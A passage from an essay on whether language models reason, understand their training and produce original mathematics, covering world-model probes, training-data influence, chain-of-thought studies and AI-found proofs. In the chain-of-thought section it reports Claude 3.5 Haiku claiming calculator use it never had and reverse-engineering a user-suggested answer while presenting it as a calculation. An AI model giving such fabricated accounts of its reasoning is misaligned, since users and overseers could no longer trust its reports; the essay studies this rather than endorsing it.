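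From about move 30, the network increasingly often computes the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board becomes readable. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so it may be able to use simpler rules. Its predictions still change when its internal board is edited, and Nanda and co-authors think that it uses both the board and the simpler rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that its chance of making an illegal move rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, just before the end.

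The results are more troubling for a version trained on real championship games. Vafa and co-authors, as described by Cao and colleagues, found that it did not treat a position as the same when different openings had led to it. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Good players choose only some of the legal moves, so the network could do well on their games by learning what usually comes next. This supports Vafa's complaint that models have rules but no stable picture of the world, though the network trained on random games did form a fairly good picture by learning to predict moves.

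Strong chess players can follow a game from the moves alone, and some play blindfold. Chase and Simon found that their memory for positions also depends on familiarity, so a dependence on familiar games doesn't mean there is no board in mind.

### Which documents an answer depends on

We can also ask which training documents led a model to give an answer. We could test this directly by removing a document, retraining the model and comparing its answers, but that takes far too much computing. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how much each of 5 million documents from the training data of two models had changed the probability of the model's answer.

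They asked each model 40 questions about facts, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope between two points. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| | Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Larger model (35 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found for questions about facts | 55% | 30% |
| Answer found for questions in mathematics | 7.4% | 0% |

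For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in other documents in the sample, but those documents had little influence on the model.

Many of the documents that influenced the models' mathematical answers showed how to do the mathematics. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. The same documents tended to influence the answers to different slope questions, whatever the numbers. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

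The sample was a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues admit that it may have missed rare documents containing the exact answers. They think this unlikely, since the documents they found were so relevant and the questions needed only simple subtraction and multiplication. The study covers three kinds of easy mathematics in two models. They also accept that models sometimes retrieve answers to questions that appeared often enough in training.

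"Retrieval" is a good word for how such a model answers a question about the tallest mountain, but it fits the slopes less well. The slope between the points (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1) = 3. If the model learned the formula but not this particular answer, one could say that it retrieves the formula, but it still has to put in the numbers and work out the result. We would normally say that a student who does this has calculated the slope. If Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" covers applying a remembered method to new numbers, it also covers most of what schools teach.

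Nobody can rank everything a person has read by its influence on an answer, but we know that people store facts and skills differently. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

### Whether the chain of thought does the work

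A reasoning model also calculates in the text it writes before it answers. That text may affect the answer without being a true account of how the model reached it. In an extreme case, the New York experiment, rows of dots helped the model even though they described nothing. Each extra token gives the network another round of calculation, and later tokens can draw on the results. William Merrill, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is "meaningful in any sense".

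Written reasoning can also look meaningful but have little effect on the answer. Shi and co-authors removed about half of the steps written by some open models with hardly any loss of accuracy. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts that the usual training encourages models to describe their reasoning truthfully.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both true and false accounts of how it reached its answers. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it worked out the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step was to multiply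 the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented this as a calculation.

Students who have seen the answer at the back of the book also do this, and believable conclusions similarly swayed the people in Evans's experiments. Patients with severe aphasia show more clearly that people can reason without putting their reasoning into words.

More recent work suggests that the written steps matter more as problems get harder. Dalton notes that other researchers in 2026 found fewer unnecessary steps on difficult problems. Dalton tested this on sums of up to six digits, comparing Olmo 3 at three stages of post-training. Only the model from the last stage, which rewards correct answers, did significantly better when it wrote out its working, gaining 6.2 points. On longer sums, it also kept improving as Dalton let it write more.

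Dalton then gave each version's chains of thought to the other versions and asked them for the answer. All three versions did better with text from the final version than with text from the earlier ones, and they did about equally well when given the same text. So the last stage of training had improved what the model wrote, and even the less trained versions could use the improved text.

To find out which parts of the text mattered, Dalton blocked the model's access to one statement at a time. Blocking a statement about a carry changed what the final version wrote next more than blocking a random statement did, while blocking statements that repeated the question or formatted the text made little difference. The version from the middle stage was about as sensitive to the carries, but its working helped it much less, so relying on the carry steps isn't enough if those steps are wrong. Olmo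 3 is a small model, and its final version sometimes never stopped writing. Dalton analysed only the answers it finished.

People need written intermediate steps for similar reasons. Most adults can add 36 and 59 in their heads, but if they are adding two six-digit numbers on paper and someone erases the carried 1s halfway through, they will probably have to start again.

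## Whether new ideas are recombinations of old ones

People worked out how to add numbers and follow board games long ago. A critic may accept that a model has learned methods for these tasks, even methods nobody taught it, and still hold that it can't have a new idea because it can only rearrange ideas in its training data. This would distinguish models from people only if people's new ideas are more than rearrangements of old ones.

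### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three ways of having a new idea. You can combine familiar ideas that don't usually go together, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. You can explore a way of thinking within its existing rules, as a poet does when writing a sonnet. Or you can transform the rules to allow ideas they had excluded. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped writing music in a home key, and so did August Kekulé when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists pictured such molecules as open chains.

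Boden thought transformation surprises us most because the new idea was impossible under the old rules, not just unlikely. It is also the kind of creativity that critics of language models can most plausibly claim only people have.

Still, people who transform the rules don't start from nothing. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found new geometries by keeping most of Euclid's axioms and replacing the one about parallel lines. Hume said that the mind can augment and diminish its materials as well as compound them, and replacing one axiom seems to fit that description. So whether transforming counts as recombining depends on how broadly we define the term. Asking whether someone changed a rule that everyone else had kept is more useful than arguing about the definition.

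### What patents and citations show

In 2015 Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied how often inventors combine existing technologies, using United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. About 77% of the patents had at least two codes, and roughly 60% had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. These shares stayed fairly steady for more than a century even as new codes became rare, so inventors kept finding new combinations of mostly existing technologies.

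The patent codes probably exaggerate how much of invention is combination. A clerk who has to describe a strange machine with existing codes will pick the two or three closest, so the patent will look like a combination however the inventor came up with the machine.

In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues did something similar with 17.9 million scientific papers. They looked at which pairs of journals appeared together in each paper's reference list, and compared this with how often the pairs would occur by chance. Papers did best when most of their pairs were very conventional and a few were unusual. About 9% of these became "hits", the 5% of papers cited most, compared with 5% of all papers. Reference lists show what scientists had read, though, not how they got their ideas.

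A new idea is sometimes a combination of facts already in print. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested treating Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

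### Patel's question

Developers train language models on far more medical papers than Swanson could have read. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* repeated the question in February 2025. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such discoveries but nobody had asked them, and by 2025 was less sure. Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer.

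At the time, this was a better argument against the models than the complaint that they recombine. If people make many discoveries by combining what they know, and the models had stored more than any person, then the models lacked something other than knowledge. Perhaps they failed to notice which facts belonged together. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the general's story but didn't use it until someone told them it might help.

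The question has less force now that models have made connections of this kind. The clearest case is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, because people understand the proof well and know which parts had already been published.

### Erdős's grid

The problem is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains how Erdős improved on this. If you shrink the spacing to 1/5, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps right and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far enough from the edge now has 12 neighbours at distance 1. On a 16 by 16 grid, the number of pairs one unit apart rises from 480 to 976.

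To get more neighbours, you need a number that is the sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 = 5 × 13 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so with a spacing of 1/√65, each point has 16 neighbours. Multiplying 65 by 17 gives 1,105 and 32 neighbours, and multiplying again by 29 gives 32,045 and 64 neighbours.

But these neighbours are many steps away, so the grid must be large or most of them will fall outside it. On the 16 by 16 grid, a spacing of 1/√65 gives only 912 pairs, fewer than a spacing of 1/5 does. Going from 16 neighbours to 32 takes roughly 17 times as many points, going from 32 to 64 takes 29 times as many, and the next doubling takes 37 times as many. Because this multiple keeps rising, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every other arrangement.

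### How the model generalised the grid

The model found a way to keep each doubling from requiring more than the one before. We can write a point a steps to the right and b steps up as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors have the same length, so dividing the first by the second gives a number of length 1, (3 + 4i)/5. This is the move of three steps right and four up on the grid with spacing 1/5. Each ordinary prime that splits like this provides more moves of length 1, and Erdős's method has to keep using new, larger primes.

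The alternative is to keep the same primes and enlarge the number system by adding √5, then √13, and so on. In a system f times as large, a single prime such as 101 can split into f pairs of factors instead of one. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, which yield a great many moves of length 1. The number of moves therefore keeps multiplying as the system grows, without any new primes.

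A number such as a + b√5 also corresponds to the point (a, b) on a grid, so a system with many added numbers gives a grid in many dimensions. The model took the points of this grid in a bounded region and flattened them onto the plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, in which each increase in f multiplies the number of points by at most a fixed factor and the number of pairs one unit apart by a larger one. If each step multiplied the number of points by a million and doubled the number of neighbours of each point, the number of neighbours would grow like n^0.05, which eventually exceeds what Erdős's grid can achieve.

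Factorisation works less well in larger number systems, and their grids become sparser. If these problems grew too quickly, they would cancel the gain. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that there are endless towers of number systems, each containing the one before, in which the problems do not grow too quickly. Number theorists had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres tightly in many dimensions.

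The version that Alon and colleagues worked out in full gives only a very small improvement, at least about n^(1 + 6 × 10^-38) pairs of points one unit apart. One of them, Will Sawin, later raised the exponent to 1.014, and the best proven upper limit is about 1.333. In an example that Understanding AI built in a similar way, 1,345 points have 5,916 such pairs, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, so any fixed exponent above 1 refutes it.

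### Why nobody had found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things at once:

- spend a lot of time on this conjecture
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős kept saying that he believed it
- expect enough from other number systems to put a lot of work into them
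- know enough about towers of number systems to see that existing theorems supply the one needed.

Only the last of these is about knowledge. The others are about what a person is willing to try, and a model doesn't risk wasting years of a career.

Sawin gives a more specific reason. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and let the grid grow within it. This gives the same result as Erdős's grid, whichever system you choose. The result improves only if the system grows too, but a mathematician who saw no gain from one larger system would have no reason to try a sequence of them.

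Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He briefly looked for a counterexample using many number systems of limited size and also thought of letting the size increase, but found this "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such difficult problems for longer without getting overwhelmed.

### Whether the idea was original

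Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He points out that the model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, went through many ideas quickly, and worked methodically once it reached the important one. This evidence depends on an accurate record of the model's working, and OpenAI published a rewritten version of that record.

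Understanding AI argues instead that the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several fields but did not invent any new techniques. Alon and colleagues trace nearly every part of the argument to earlier work. Mathematicians had already counted the moves of length 1 in a fixed number system and built towers in which chosen primes keep splitting. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier and spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent reading the proof, they would have found one. She adds that they had no particular reason to meet or to look.

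These views are compatible. Shankar describes the choice of which parts to combine, and Understanding AI describes the parts themselves. Every part of Swanson's discovery was also in print already, and we still usually call it a discovery.

It is harder to say whether the model transformed anything in Boden's sense. Someone who sees the problem as one about points on a plane will feel that the model broke a rule by leaving the plane. Shankar says number theorists often fix a prime and vary the number system, though they less often use a tower to do it. An idea can break the rules of one field and be ordinary in another, so experts may agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the idea is a transformation or a combination.

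According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to this idea to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Erdős conjectured that if you add the members of a set of numbers to one another, and also multiply them, at least one of the two sets of results must be very large.

### How long a hint an expert would need

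The Fields Medalist Tim Gowers proposes asking how far an idea is from what experts know, instead of whether it is new. He at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to take a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

Gowers and his colleagues at Cambridge measure the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits (zeros and ones), of the shortest hint from which experts could reconstruct it. Length alone isn't quite enough, because an expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints. So Gowers suggests measuring something like 2^k + t, where t is the time an expert needs to find the proof with the hint.

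The formula balances the length of the hint against the work that remains. If a 10-bit hint leaves an expert with 1,000 hours of work, the total is 2^10 + 1,000, or 2,024. A 20-bit hint might cut the work to 10 hours, but 2^20 is over a million, so the total would be far higher. The difficulty of the proof is the lowest total over all possible hints. Gowers admits that the formula leaves out some things, including the time an expert would spend following up bad hints.

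For the unit distance proof, he suggests that the hints might be:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Use a sequence of larger and larger number systems, but keep the primes small.

A book of hints would have a very short code for "look for a counterexample", because mathematicians need that hint often. But the hint would have surprised the experts in this case, and Gowers thinks a surprising hint should count for more. An expert who thinks there is only one chance in 64 that the conjecture is false learns six bits from this hint, since 64 = 2^6, even though the book might encode it in a single bit. Sawin, who provided the hint about number systems, thought an expert would probably still need more help after it.

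Even so, Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. He compares it with the list of hints an expert would have needed for a related Erdős problem, about how few different distances n points can have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled that problem with several surprising ideas that had no obvious connection to it, and Gowers guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that the list for their proof would have been much longer.

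Some evidence supports the measure in this case. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint. OpenAI's chart showed that the more powerful internal model solved the problem about half the time when it could write as much as the company allowed, so its success was not a rare accident.

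The measure depends on who the experts are. In 1950 nobody could have followed a hint about towers of number systems, because Golod and Shafarevich had not yet proved their theorem. It is also easy to write a short list of hints once you know the answer. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to find this proof himself, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Gowers himself bet that AI would soon solve problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than they had looked.

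### The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had tried to prove for more than 20 years. The conjecture is about long lists of unknown numbers, each between 0 and 999, with many requirements such as "x is 3 more than y", where 0 comes after 999. If all the requirements can hold at once, the numbers are easy to find, because guessing one determines the others. In some lists, nearly all the requirements can hold, but not quite all, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture says roughly that telling these two kinds of list apart is as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe no one can solve quickly.

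In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction". A code here is a way of writing out a message at great length so that someone can check it by reading only a few places. Researchers had relied on a few known codes, such as the long code, which turns a 3-bit message into 256 bits. Moshkovitz had hoped for a proof using a different, more natural code, and called what the model found "alien craziness".

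This is better evidence of a new idea than the unit distance proof, because an expert who knew the usual tools did not recognise this one. But she wrote these messages on the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and she complained that the paper was very badly written. The construction may still turn out to have familiar parts. The mathematician Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, joked that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians.

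The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number. For one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, written for the proof checker Lean. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked it within a day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes their statement that they have "full confidence" in it.

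Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes a good deal of combination. He set out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new and had shocked him. The argument also descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in the late 1960s found a simple proof of a similar statement about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 can be zero at most 100 times, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can't be more than ten solutions.

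You can differentiate a polynomial to find how many times a root is repeated, but you can't differentiate a whole number, so this step has no obvious counterpart for primes. Claude suggested replacing it with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. To count primes up to X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge expected this detail to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

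Gick and Holyoak's students also had to adjust the general's plan before it would fit the tumour. In the Riemann proof, finding the substitute was much harder than noticing the analogy, which number theorists had known for decades. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then far outpaced him. This is one person's account of his own discovery, and he works for the company that makes Claude. People often remember only part of how they made a discovery, as Dunbar found with the biologists.

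In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, with help from Claude, measured how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on and compared it with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three proofs that people found. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the others. In 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields, also the highest share. Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, mostly by file name. A proof this long can also draw on more fields simply because of its length, so the 29% is more informative than the count of 12.

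As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In March, Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. If the proof makes such a link, it is a combination of existing ideas that solved what many people considered the most important open problem in mathematics. People also can't easily claim afterwards that the problem was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as the sign of a very capable AI.

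### Proofs that people do not yet understand

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass those ideas on. An intelligible proof also lets you check a result yourself, at least in principle. A computer can check a formal proof line by line even when no person finds it intelligible. The magazine goes further in its summary of their essay, saying that the AI proofs have given people no insight or understanding.

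This is true of the Riemann proof for now. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Most mathematicians are like the truster, who gets 5,050 from a formula that a teacher supplied. Alpöge published no readable paper. The written version is about 60,000 pages long (he was joking when he said it was over 250,000), and he expects that most of it is unnecessary.

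The objection doesn't apply to the unit distance proof. Alon and colleagues improved it while writing it out in a few pages that a graduate student in number theory can follow. Bloom says it has taught people something about the problem, though less than a proof of the conjecture would have. The Riemann proof may also become intelligible. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, asks his colleagues to focus less on being first to prove something and more on explaining proofs and finding better ones.

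Whether people understand a proof is also a separate question from whether the model that found it does. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas but gave few proofs, and others spent decades working out why the formulas are true. Nobody concludes that he understood nothing about them. Conversely, a reader may understand a proof that a student recites without following it.

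To find out whether a model understands its proof, we would have to ask it to do what philosophers look for in people, such as explain the proof, simplify it or apply its ideas to another problem. We have a little evidence of this kind. Gasarch reports that a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of that proof achieves, and it answered by combining claims from across the paper. But both models had the argument in front of them, and a good student can explain someone else's proof.

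### Training a model on old text

The models that found these proofs had been trained on almost everything mathematicians have published, so it is hard to say how much they added. As a cleaner test, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

General relativity is a good example because much of the material for it was available to Einstein in 1911. He had already realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Riemann had founded the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and his work was in print. Einstein took it up in 1912, after his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it. But he also dropped physicists' assumption that gravity is a force acting in a flat space. General relativity is therefore one of the best examples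 of a discovery that was both a combination and a transformation.

The test is hard to run in practice. A modern introduction to an old book can reveal the answer, so researchers have to check the date of every text. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use today. A group based at the University of Zurich has trained models on text with cutoff dates of 1913 and later, but these models have only four billion weights, and the group intends them for studying how people of the time thought. Nobody would expect a model of that size to discover relativity whatever its training data, so we would learn little about recombination from its failure.

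In early 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried a smaller version of the test on AI co-scientist, a research system made by Google. He asked it how certain pieces of DNA get into so many different species of bacteria, which his team had worked out over several years but not yet published. Within two days, the system's top suggestion was the right one, that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses. The system had an earlier paper by the team that contained a good part of the answer, and Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been in print and the system had put them together. This is roughly what Swanson did with fish oil, though Swanson chose the question himself.

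That difference also matters for the test with old text. A researcher who asks a model trained only on text up to 1911 whether gravity might be the curvature of space has already given it most of the discovery. Gowers's measure suggests instead starting with a very vague question, adding hints one at a time, and counting how many the model needs. Researchers could then compare models with one another, and perhaps with physicists of 1911.

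Testing a model on an unsolved problem doesn't require filtering its training data, because nobody has written the answer yet. Models passed this test on the unit distance problem, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. But people had posed all three problems and said they were worth solving. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions too.
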